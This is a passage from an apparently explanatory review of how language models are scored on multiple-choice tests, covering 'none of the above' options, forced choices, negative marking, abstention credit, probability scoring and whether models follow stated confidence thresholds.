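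The wording of the no-answer option also matters. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters correctly chose that option 32.3% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" and 13.4% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found".

#### Why the test needs intact lists

A model that always chose "None of the above" would score 100% on the altered lists, and one that always abstained would score 100% on the deletion test. Tam and colleagues trained a Llama model on examples that included "None of the above". Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong, so part of the gain apparently came from choosing the option more readily.

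Raman and colleagues found the same tendency in models that reason at length. "None of the above" was right on 25% of their items, but reasoning models chose it 55.8% of the time and other models 30.1%. The reasoning models often wrote that the question might be a trick.

The tester should therefore mix altered and intact lists under one prompt and report how often the model rejects each kind. A model that rejects 90% of the altered lists and 5% of the intact ones can tell them apart, while one that rejects 90% and 60% tends to reject lists of either kind. Kim and Jung's results lack this control because their prompt for the intact lists didn't offer ABSTAIN. Some of GPT-5's 88.4% could come from a general tendency to abstain, although its high accuracy makes a large effect unlikely.

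#### Reasoning or memory

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) also uses replacement, but to test whether models rely on memorised answers. A model that has seen a question in training may recall the words of its answer. If "None of the other answers" replaces those words, recall no longer leads to the right letter, and the model has to reject each of the other options. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU, a public test, and 50% on a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. On MMLU in English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 89% to 65%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the larger average loss on MMLU as a sign of memorised answers.

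The evidence for memorisation is weaker than the paper suggests. If models had memorised the questions, they should lose more in the language the questions first appeared in. The abstract reports this pattern, but the average loss was slightly smaller in the original language on both tests: 56.9% in English against 58.4% in Spanish on MMLU, which was written in English, and 49.8% in Spanish against 50.2% in English on the private set, which was written in Spanish.

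Two other factors could explain much of the loss. The prompt asked for only the letter, so most models could not work through the options before answering. Some models also avoided the phrase. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 9% on the altered MMLU questions, where random guessing would get about 25%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that such models had learned that the phrase is rarely the right answer.

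The subject scores for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, suggest that the main difference between subjects is whether the answer can be calculated. On the private set in English, its chance-corrected accuracy in mathematics was 98% with both the original and the altered lists, but in psychology it fell from 85% to 26% with the altered lists. A model that can derive the answer only has to check whether it is listed, but in psychology it may identify the right option mainly by comparing it with the others.

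### The "least incorrect option" hypothesis

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, propose that models often pick the option they rate highest without ruling out the others. If so, a model would pick the next best option when the right one is removed.

To test this hypothesis, Wang, Zhao and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, and left out mathematics. They then asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question. On MMLU, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right options but also 27% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options and 58% of the wrong ones. When they replaced the right option with meaningless text and told GPT-4o that it could respond "no answer", it did so on about 60% of the questions. They see these results as support for the hypothesis,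 though a general tendency to say "yes" could also explain the true-or-false results.

If the hypothesis is right, models should reject a list more often when the remaining options are less plausible. Munot found this on a task of choosing passages that help answer a question. The three decision models selected "none of the above" every time when the passages came from unrelated questions, but only 79% to 88% of the time when the passages were the question's own distractors. On a legal task with plausible distractors, they selected it 7% to 37% of the time. Similarly, *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that models answering questions about videos stayed about as confident when the right option was removed, and usually moved to the most plausible distractor.

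One of Kim and Jung's examples seems to fit the hypothesis. GPT-5-mini correctly calculated the sum of a series as about 1.58198 and chose 1.581 from the original list. After 1.581 was deleted, it calculated the same value, wrote that the closest choice was 1.618, and chose that. The original key was only an approximate match, which may encourage a model to accept a choice that is only close.

Other results fit poorly with the idea that models choose the least incorrect option. In addition problems from Góral and colleagues, models that chose a wrong number took the one nearer the true sum only about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When the options were unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one every time, although neither noun is closer to being a correct sum. GPT-5 abstained on nine in ten solved items, which also shows that a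 model can reject every option in a list.

The hypothesis describes a tendency that is strongest where the model judges options by comparing them and weakest where it can calculate the answer. It doesn't explain the choice between "chair" and "apple", which looks more like the model following the prompt.

### Is the model right to obey?

A model told to respond only with A or B can reasonably choose one of them even if both are wrong. Test-takers also have reason to assume that one of the options is right. Suppose that one list in a hundred is faulty and that half of a model's mistakes produce an unlisted value. When a model that solves 60% of the items gets an answer that isn't listed, the list is faulty only about 4% of the time. The model has probably made a mistake, and if wrong answers aren't penalized, it loses nothing by picking the most likely option. For a model that solves 97% of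 the items, the list is faulty about 40% of the time, so assuming that a right answer is listed becomes much less safe as models improve.

GPT-5-mini made this assumption explicitly in another of Kim and Jung's examples, a graph puzzle whose answer is 3. With 3 deleted from the choices, the model wrote that 3 was missing, that a better-known version of the puzzle has the answer 6, and that 6 must therefore be the intended answer. This reasoning could well earn the mark on a real exam with a misprint.

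People do something similar. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 30 addition problems, three of which had no right option, and let them type any reply. Many still chose a wrong option. The exact rate is uncertain because the study reports that volunteers spotted an average of 2.02 faulty problems, but its other counts (14 people spotted none and 15 missed only one) allow an average of at most 1.86.

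The objection holds for the prompts that order the model to choose. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks a wrong sum after such an order, the tester learns that it obeyed, but not whether it noticed that neither answer was right. The objection also weakens the results from the condition with a warning, because that prompt still included "Respond solely with A or B". When Góral and colleagues dropped that instruction in a follow-up test with no warning, rejections rose from 9% to 84%.

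A model can't reasonably assume that one option is right once the prompt permits it to reject them all. In Kim and Jung's main test, ABSTAIN was an allowed answer and the prompt said when to use it, so a model that followed the prompt would have abstained. Their other prompts give a rough idea of how much this assumption matters. Gemini-3.0-Flash made forced choices on 31.2% of solved items when the prompt only allowed abstention, and on 9.1% when the prompt told it to abstain if no option was correct. About 22 percentage points may therefore come from a reasonable assumption about tests, while the remaining 9 are failures to follow a clear instruction.

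### What a forced choice says about the original score

A model can solve a question and still pick a wrong option when the right one is removed from the list. Its correct answer to the original question wasn't a guess, so the tester shouldn't deduct the item from the accuracy score. GPT-5-mini, for example, calculated 1.58198 whether or not 1.581 was on the list.

However, the score depends on every list containing a right answer. Suppose a quarter of a model's lists contain no right answer, and the option to abstain doesn't change its accuracy on the rest. At the rates Kim and Jung measured, GPT-5 would choose a wrong option on about 4.2% of all lists and Claude Sonnet 5 on about 7.7%. Their original accuracies differ by only 1.6 points, and for both models most of these errors would come from the lists without a right answer.

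A model that makes forced choices on solved items, taking the nearest option when its correct result is missing, may do the same when its result is wrong. On an ordinary test, the nearest option will sometimes be right by luck, as it was for Claude 3 Opus on the semicircle problem. If the forced-choice rate is high, the tester should read the working behind some of the model's right answers before counting them all as solved.

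## Choosing a scoring rule for wrong answers and abstentions

Under accuracy scoring, a model gets no points for abstaining but sometimes gets one for guessing. A tester can change this by deducting points for wrong answers or by giving partial credit for abstentions. Either method can change how the models rank, and it also changes what a model should do when it is unsure.

### When answering pays

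Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $L$ points and an abstention earns 0. Testers call this negative marking, and $L$ is the error penalty. If the model's preferred option has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is more than the 0 points for abstaining when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

The value $t$ is the answering threshold. With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right and abstain when it is less likely. A tester who chooses the threshold first can calculate the penalty as $L = t/(1-t)$.

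| Error penalty $L$ | Answering threshold $t$ | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| $1/(n-1)$, or 1/4 with five options | $1/n$, or 20% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula but mistakenly pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

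Instead of deducting points, the tester can give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for an abstention. Answering then earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns $t$, so the threshold is unchanged. The ranking of the models is unchanged too, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out. If a model gets $R$ items right and $W$ wrong and abstains on $K$, with $N$ items in all, then

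$$(1+L)(R + tK) - LN = R - LW$$

The left side is the total with abstention credit, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by a constant. The right side is the total with penalties. The conversion is the same for every model, so both scoring rules rank the models in the same order.

This holds for a fixed set of replies, but test-takers might behave differently when told about a reward than when told about a penalty. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* describes three experiments on how such wording affects people's guessing.

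### Two models under each rule

On a hypothetical test of 1,000 five-option items, Model A solves 600 and guesses at random on the other 400, getting 80 of them right and 320 wrong on average. Model B solves 650 and abstains on 350.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 680 | 650 |
| Wrong answers cost 1/4 | 600 | 650 |
| Abstentions earn 1/5 | 680 | 720 |
| Wrong answers cost 1 | 360 | 650 |
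| Abstentions earn 1/2 | 680 | 825 |
| Wrong answers cost 3 | −280 | 650 |
| Wrong answers cost 9 | −2,200 | 650 |

A leads B in accuracy by 68% to 65%, although B solves 50 more items. The two models tie when $680 - 320L = 650$, which gives a penalty $L$ of about 0.09 points per wrong answer. Any larger penalty, including the classic quarter of a point, puts B ahead.

Large penalties produce odd totals. With a penalty of 3, A scores below a model that abstains on the whole test, even though A solved 600 items. That ranking is right for someone who would rather have no answer than one with a 20% chance of being right, but A's score is a poor summary of how much mathematics it can do.

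Kalai and colleagues found something close to this example when they tested four models on 4,326 factual questions with free-text answers. They added a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. With this safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with a penalty of 1 (right answers minus wrong answers) rose from 43 to 52 points per hundred questions. Those figures imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%.

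The safeguard also lowered accuracy but raised the penalized score for the other three models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the safeguard in all four cases. Going by the rounded figures, though, the safeguard raises GPT-5's score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of a point, and Gemini's only when it is more than about half a point.

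### The correction for guessing

Negative marking is much older than language models. Frary explains that when multiple-choice tests came into wide use, many educators regarded points gained by guessing as undeserved. They also thought the scores were too high, because students scored lower on comparable short-answer tests. The correction for guessing, with its penalty of $1/(n-1)$, lowered the scores. Frary considers the name a serious misnomer, because the corrected score doesn't show what a student would have got without guessing, and prefers "formula scoring".

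This classic penalty sets the threshold for answering at chance accuracy. Blind guessing then gains nothing on average, but a model that can rule out even one wrong option still raises its expected score by answering.

A test-taker who wants the highest expected score never has a reason to abstain under this rule. If one of the $n$ options must be right, their probabilities add up to 1, so the largest can't be below $1/n$. Massengill and Shuford (1966) showed this for two and three options in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*. They rescaled the rule so that a skipped item earns $1/n$ of a point, and found that skipping ties with answering only when the test-taker considers every option equally likely. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) reaches the same result and recommends plain number-right scoring, partly because that method still works when test-takers have different motives or judge their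 own uncertainty badly.

Early test instructions told students not to guess when unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected that students who ignored this advice would probably outscore equally able students who followed it. According to Frary, almost all later instructions encourage guessing after eliminating an option and discourage only wild guesses.

#### Lord's justification

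If the correction doesn't give abstaining a higher expected score than guessing, its main possible benefit is to reduce the effect of luck on scores. Frederic Lord gave the best-known argument for this in 1975. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* states the argument's premise, which is that test-takers omit only items on which they would otherwise guess completely at random. If that is true and they omit any items, the formula score is more reliable than the number-right score.

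In the two-model example, the number of right answers among A's 400 guesses has a standard deviation of 8. Each correct guess earns a point and avoids a quarter-point deduction, so A's total has a standard deviation of 10 points. Guessing adds no variation to B's total. The deduction cancels the average gain from guessing, but the model has to abstain to remove the variation.

*Formula Scoring and Validity* (Lord, 1962) found, in a restricted mathematical setting, that dropping the correction for guessing generally lowers a test's validity only slightly when validity is measured as a correlation. The loss may not be small when measured in test length, because a corrected test could be shorter and equally valid.

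Whether people meet Lord's condition is unclear. In a 1977 experiment by Frary and Lawrence Cross, students later did better than chance on items they had omitted, so omitting them had lost points. William Angoff and William Schrader found no sign of this in large samples in 1984, but Mark Albanese reanalysed their results and estimated above-chance success in one phase of the study. Frary concludes that the benefits and harms of formula scoring are usually minimal. It best suits highly speeded tests and very difficult tests with low pass marks, where many people can't eliminate even one option on many items. A benchmark that is far too hard for the models taking it resembles the difficult tests.

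### Penalties and willingness to take risks

The main objection to negative marking is that it measures willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. Of two students with the same partial knowledge, the one more willing to take a risk will answer more items and usually score higher.

For *The don't know option in progress testing* (2015), Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues tested 337 radiology residents in the Netherlands. Each resident answered 100 true-or-false items with a "don't know" option and a penalty for wrong answers, then 100 comparable items with neither. Scores on the second set, which counted only correct answers, explained 27% of the variation in scores on the first, after the researchers allowed for gender, training length and test version. How often a resident chose "don't know", which the researchers took as a sign of avoiding risk, explained another 8%, with a small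 allowance for gender differences in that effect.

The 8% may partly reflect knowledge. The number-right test was a noisy measure, with an average reliability of 0.62 within each year of training, so it can't have fully accounted for what the residents knew. The penalised test had a reliability of 0.74, which Ravesloot and colleagues count in its favour. But any consistent trait raises reliability, including consistent caution, so some of that gain could come from the tendency they were worried about.

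Other studies differ on how much risk-taking matters. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, people answered practice questions from SAT history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Measured attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination…* contrasts a 1999 study, in which students more willing to take risks left fewer blanks and did better, with a 2016 study that found no effect of risk attitudes on response patterns.

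The SAT, the American college-admission test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer (Quartz, *This is what the new SAT will be like*). The College Board (2014) announced that it would drop the penalty in the redesigned test, which it first gave in spring 2016. Its stated reason was that number-right scoring is simpler and more transparent, and it didn't mention risk-taking in the announcement. Other exams kept their penalties longer. VoxEU's *Precision versus bias in multiple choice exams* describes a Turkish university entrance exam with five options and a quarter-point deduction.

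Models, like students, differ in how readily they answer, but the objection to penalizing wrong answers is weaker for models. An admissions office wants to know what a student has learned, and the student's caution makes that harder to measure. Someone who uses a model is affected by its caution as well as its knowledge. The objection still applies when a tester wants to measure knowledge alone, because a penalty could lower the score of a model that knows a lot but abstains too often.

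### Scoring partial knowledge and confidence

Some rules require more than a single letter or an abstention. Suppose that on the pencil problem, a model gives 12 euros a 5% chance of being right, 15 euros 25%, 18 euros 60%, 21 euros 10% and 27 euros 0%.

Under **elimination scoring**, the model lists the options it rules out as wrong. Each distractor ruled out earns $1/(n-1)$ of a point, so ruling out 12, 21 and 27 earns 3/4 of a point. In one version, the model scores 0 for the item if it rules out the right answer. In another, it loses a full point for that mistake but keeps the credit for any distractors. Under the second version, eliminating an option raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is below $1/n$.

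The version without a deduction rewards blind guessing more than accuracy scoring does. A model that knows nothing and rules out two of five options at random keeps the right answer 60% of the time and earns half a point when it does, for an average of 0.30. Deducting a point for eliminating the right answer reduces that average to zero.

Under **confidence-based marking**, the model gives an answer and a confidence level. On a common scale, a right answer earns 1 point at low confidence, 2 at medium and 3 at high, while a wrong answer loses 0, 2 and 6 points respectively. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, the expected scores are $p$, $4p-2$ and $9p-6$. Medium confidence therefore gives the highest expected score when $p$ is between about 67% and 80%, and high confidence does above 80%. At 60%, the model should choose low confidence, so a right answer earns 1 of a possible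 3 points.

**Probability scoring** uses the whole set of probabilities. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability $q_i$ that the model gives each option and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others:

$$\sum_i (q_i - y_i)^2$$

For the pencil problem, the Brier score is 0.05² + 0.25² + 0.40² + 0.10² + 0², or 0.235. Brier scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), so subtracting half the score from 1 gives a mark between 0 and 1, in this case about 0.88.

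If a model believes each answer $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$ but reports $q_i$, it should expect a Brier score of $\sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2 + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$. The model's report affects only the first sum, which is smallest when the model reports what it believes. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* calls a rule with this property strictly proper and describes courses that score exams this way. Massengill and Shuford argued in 1966 that, of the methods they compared, only this kind of measurement could separate guessing from higher degrees of knowledge.

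Under **answer-until-correct scoring**, the model is told when it is wrong and can try again. With five options, a correct first attempt earns 1 point, a correct second attempt earns 0.75, and so on down to 0 for the fifth.

The table gives the marks for the same beliefs when they are accurate and when they are not. The middle column is for a different item, where the model has these beliefs but the 25% option is correct.

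| Rule, with five options | The 60% option is right | The 25% option is right | Average with no knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Penalty of 1/4 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 | 0 (abstains) | 0 (abstains) | 0 (abstains) |
| Elimination, no deduction | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Elimination, with deduction | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Confidence-based, out of 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Probability, from the Brier score | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
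| Answer until correct | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A score of 50% can therefore mean no knowledge under one scoring rule and a fair amount under another. Anyone who publishes such a score should also report what a model with no knowledge would score under the same rule.

Elimination marking may also cause fewer side effects in people than a plain penalty. *Assessing engineering students with multiple choice exams* (2017) cites a life sciences study in which it reduced anxiety, raised performance and introduced no gender bias.

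### Thirty-one models under six alternatives

In *Check The Scoreboard*, Balepur and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to 31 language models. They drew 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, and compared accuracy with six alternatives: negative marking, elimination with and without a deduction, confidence-based marking, probability scoring and answer-until-correct scoring. Each rule had its own prompt, which explained how to respond and how responses would be scored. A reworded version of the accuracy prompt served as a control.

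They then measured how closely each ranking agreed with the ranking by accuracy, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders. These are the results for ARC:

| Scoring rule | Agreement with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 |
| Accuracy, reworded prompt | 0.93 |
| Probability scoring | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination, either version | 0.80 |

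On ARC, negative marking changed the models' order no more than rewording the instructions did. Most of these models score above 94% on ARC, so small differences can move a model several places. On the two harder tests, agreement calculated from the published ranks is about 0.95 for negative marking and about 0.99 for rewording, so the penalty had a small but real effect there.

It would be a mistake to conclude that abstentions hardly affect rankings. Balepur and colleagues tested only the classic penalty of $1/(n-1)$, and Frary, following Lord, shows why that penalty should preserve the order. If test-takers answer everything under accuracy scoring, and under the penalty omit only items on which they have no idea, then

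$$\text{expected formula score} = \frac{n}{n-1} \times \text{expected number right} - \frac{N}{n-1}$$

For any model that answers every item, the score with the penalty is 1.25 times the number of right answers, minus 250. If Model B guessed on its 350 unsolved items, it would expect 720 right answers and a penalized score of 1.25 × 720 − 250 = 650, the same penalized score it gets by abstaining. B scores below A only because it abstains on a test that gives no credit for abstaining.

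The accuracy prompt in *Check The Scoreboard* offered no way to abstain, which largely prevented models from abstaining at different rates. On the statistics questions of McGee and colleagues, however, GPT-5 left 17 of 73 items unanswered while other models left none. The high agreement in *Check The Scoreboard* therefore supports only the claim that switching to the classic penalty rarely changes the order much when every model answers every item. It doesn't show how far accuracy misranks models that abstain at different rates, or how a penalty of 1 or 3 would affect the order.

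Even with the mild penalty, some models' rankings changed considerably. On MMLU, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 15th to 24th. The formula converts its 86.7% accuracy to 82.3%, but it scored only 76.7% with the penalty, probably because it abstained on many items it would have got right. Command-R+, which abstained more than any other model on all three tests, scored 61.8% on MMLU, compared with the 66.8% given by the formula. Cautious students lose marks in a similar way.

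Llama 3.1 405B moved the other way, from 28th to 19th. Its MMLU score rose from 68.9% to 79.6% with the penalty. A penalty can't raise the score for a given set of answers, so the model's share of right answers must have risen by at least ten percentage points with the new prompt. Its score also rose, to 79.4%, with the reworded accuracy prompt. Something about the original prompt, perhaps the format, seems to have lowered its score, so the change in rank is weak evidence about abstention.

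Format may also explain part of the lower agreement for probability scoring. Llama 3.1 70B had 88.5% accuracy on ARC but a probability score of 0, which unreadable lists of probabilities could explain much better than poor confidence judgements. GLM-4.6 dropped from 14th to 30th on ARC, with 96.6% accuracy but a probability score of 0.483. Without it, agreement on ARC would rise from 0.86 to about 0.91.

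The elimination results have a different flaw. According to the prompt for the version with a deduction, a model would earn 1 point for each distractor it eliminated and lose $N$ points for eliminating the right answer, where $N$ is the number of options. The scoring rule that Balepur and colleagues describe is equivalent to a deduction of $N-1$. With five options, eliminating an option is worthwhile under the prompt's rule if its chance of being right is below 17%, and under the actual rule if that chance is below 20%. The difference is small, but a model that followed the prompt exactly could have eliminated too few options.

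Balepur and colleagues also compared each ranking with the one from LLM Arena, where users vote for the replies they prefer. Answer-until-correct scoring often agreed best with the users' ranking, but on SuperGPQA it required the typical model to process about 28 times as much input text as accuracy scoring did.

### What "No answer" should score

One option on a Kangaroo problem is always right, so a model whose result isn't among the options could check its work, try each option, or at least pick the most likely one. To measure how many problems a model can get right when it has to choose an option, "No answer" should score 0, the same as a wrong answer.

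Scoring without a penalty for wrong answers is fair only if the model is told about the rule. Frary recommends telling students that wrong answers carry no penalty and that they should therefore answer every question, even by guessing. A model that still abstains after being told this has failed both to follow the instruction and to solve the problem.

Lord (1973), in *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters When There Are Omitted Responses*, states that omitted items "cannot properly be treated as wrong" when estimating ability. Accuracy counts model B's 350 abstentions as wrong, so this statistical objection is a reason to use neutral credit instead. Neutral credit gives $1/n$ of a point for each abstention, which is what a blind guess would earn on average.

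Neutral credit works well for scoring replies that have already been collected, especially when the models weren't told whether to guess and some abstained much more than others. It slightly undervalues a model that abstained with partial knowledge. If a model had narrowed five options to two, guessing would have earned it half a point on average, but abstaining earns it a fifth.

A larger reward makes sense when people will act on the answers and a wrong answer does more harm than none. The tester can derive the threshold from costs. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, that an abstention costs $c$ because a person has to do the work, and that an unnoticed wrong answer costs $d$. Answering is cheaper on average when $(1-p)d < c$, so

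$$t = 1 - \frac{c}{d}$$

If a shop pays 2 euros to have someone check a price and loses 20 euros on each wrong price, the threshold is 90% and the penalty is 9. If a wrong price costs only 4 euros, the threshold is 50% and the penalty is 1. The "net score" that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6 also has a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues consider this score better than accuracy but not right for every use.

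The case for rewarding abstention is weaker when a test isn't meant for such a use. A penalty of 9 then reflects the tester's preference, and a model that answers at 80% confidence loses points on average for a choice that many users would welcome. The reward for abstaining can also be too high. If an abstention earns 0.9, a model that answers nothing gets 90% of the points.

On lists with no right option, "No answer" is the right reply and should earn the full point.

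### Failures that look like abstentions

Abstention credit rewards a model's decision not to answer when it isn't sure enough. Cut-off and unreadable replies contain no such decision. If they earn the credit anyway, and abstentions earn 0.9 points each, a model whose every reply is blank scores 900 points out of 1,000, while Model A, which solves 600 items, scores 680.

The same error is easier to miss with negative marking. Many programs record 0 for a reply they can't read. This is harmless when the score is accuracy, because a wrong answer also gets 0. With negative marking, a wrong answer loses marks and an abstention gets 0, so the program scores an unreadable reply as an abstention without anyone having decided that it should.

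Suppose model A reaches its output limit on half of the 400 items it would have guessed on, leaving it with 640 right answers, 160 wrong ones and 200 cut-off replies. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer and a score of 0 for cut-off replies, its total rises to 480, from 360 when it finished every reply. If the cut-off replies count as wrong, its total is 280.

The way blank replies are scored can change which model ranks higher. On 73 statistics questions, Gemini 2.0 got 40 right and 15 wrong, reached no conclusion on 3 and returned 15 blanks. Grok 2-vision got 46 right and 23 wrong and reached no conclusion on 4. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, Gemini leads 25 to 23 if its blanks count as abstentions but trails 10 to 23 if they count as wrong.

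Neither total is a good measure of Gemini's statistics until the tester reruns the failed requests. Any reply that still has no readable choice and isn't a real abstention should be marked wrong. It then scores $-L$ with negative marking and 0 with abstention credit. With a penalty of 9, a hundred such replies subtract 900 points from the total, so the larger the penalty, the more the result depends on finding out why each reply failed.

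## Checking whether a model follows the stated scoring rule

A penalty for wrong answers can change a model's replies only if the prompt states it. If the tester deducts points afterwards without telling the model, the score mostly reflects how readily the model answers by default. Stating the rule in the prompt lets the tester check whether the model's choice to answer depends on its chance of being right and the size of the penalty.

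### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. In their prompts, they follow the question with an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below, for example, 75%, and they add that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. When there is no penalty, the instruction is to never abstain and to make a best guess.

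Kalai and colleagues argue that when a test scores only accuracy, a model's best guess has a higher expected score than an abstention, whatever the model believes. Of the ten widely used tests they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may be favoring versions that guess.

Stating the rule can reverse a ranking even when the rule is plain accuracy. The researchers tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short-answer factual questions:

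| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini because it answers almost everything. When the prompt also states that abstaining earns nothing, GPT-5-mini scores higher. GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Without the instruction, 43% of its answers were right, but adding the instruction produced about 62 more answers per hundred questions and only about 6 more right ones.

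### Four frontier models at four penalties

Kalai and colleagues' main experiment gave four frontier models the same questions with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, which correspond to answering thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. These are the models' average scores per question, without the safeguard that made a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) quotes the figures for the two highest penalties.

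| Model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

A model that never answered would score 0, so all four models would have done better that way at penalties of 3 and 9. The scores also put an upper limit on how accurate their answers were. With a penalty of 9, a model that answers a share $c$ of the questions and gets a fraction $a$ of those right scores $c(10a - 9)$. Since $c$ can't exceed 1, Gemini's score of −1.50 means that at most 75% of its answers were right. None of the four can have been right on more than about 80% of the questions they answered, although the prompt told them to answer only if they were more than 90% confident.

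The models made some use of the rule. With a penalty of 1, stating it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating the rule also made the safeguard worth adopting at every penalty, including zero. At a penalty of zero, the researchers changed the safeguard to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence, but the same scores could also come from a model that estimates its chances fairly well and fails to compare them with the threshold. It is unclear how far the results apply to multiple choice, where a model that knows little can still rule out options and has at least a one-in-$n$ chance of being right with its best pick.

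### What following a threshold requires

Moon identifies three requirements for a model to benefit from a stated threshold:

- Abstaining must be an available reply.
- The model must compare the threshold with a probability of being right.
- The model must have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it.

Suppose a model working on the pencil problem has a 60% chance of being right if it answers 18 euros. It should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 75%. It may still answer at 75% because it doesn't treat a blank as a permitted reply, treats any threshold as a general warning to be careful, or estimates its chance of being right at 95%.

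The tester can't observe the model's estimate but can check how its responses change as the threshold $t$ rises. If the model follows the rule and its estimate for an item stays the same from one prompt to the next, raising $t$ can only turn answers into abstentions. Coverage therefore can't rise with $t$, and the model can't answer any item at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one. For example, declining an item at 50% and answering it at 75% would require an estimate both below 50% and above 75%.

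Checking individual items catches more failures than checking coverage. Suppose a model tosses a coin to decide whether to answer each item at each of four thresholds. Its coverage stays near 50%, as it could for a model that merely ignores the threshold. But only 5 of the 16 possible sequences of answers and abstentions are consistent with a fixed estimate, so the model fails the test on about 69% of the items.

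Passing doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold. A model that answers everything passes, and so does one that declines everything.

### Abstention wording and the threshold's value

Moon applied these tests to 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. There were three from each family, saved at different stages of training. The tests mainly used 1,000 short-answer trivia questions. On 500 of them, Moon stated the rule from Kalai and colleagues at several thresholds, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate.

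| Prompt | No rule | $t$ = 50% | $t$ = 75% | $t$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. That result alone doesn't show that the models were following the threshold, because the line produced 54% abstention with no rule, and a different line that only allowed "I don't know" produced 55% without a threshold. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the models should have abstained more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

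Abstention can't rise much from 93%, but that limit doesn't explain the results without the line, where abstention was low enough to rise substantially. In four other models, whose abstention with the line stayed between 38% and 66%, raising the threshold increased abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

The test on individual items also found inconsistent decisions. Without the extra line, an average of 13.5% of the items had a sequence of decisions that no fixed estimate could produce, and for the final version of OLMo 3 it was 40.1%. With the line, the average fell to 2.0%, largely because the models declined nearly everything. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 50%. When it had to answer those questions, it was right 32% of the time.

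#### Supplying the probability

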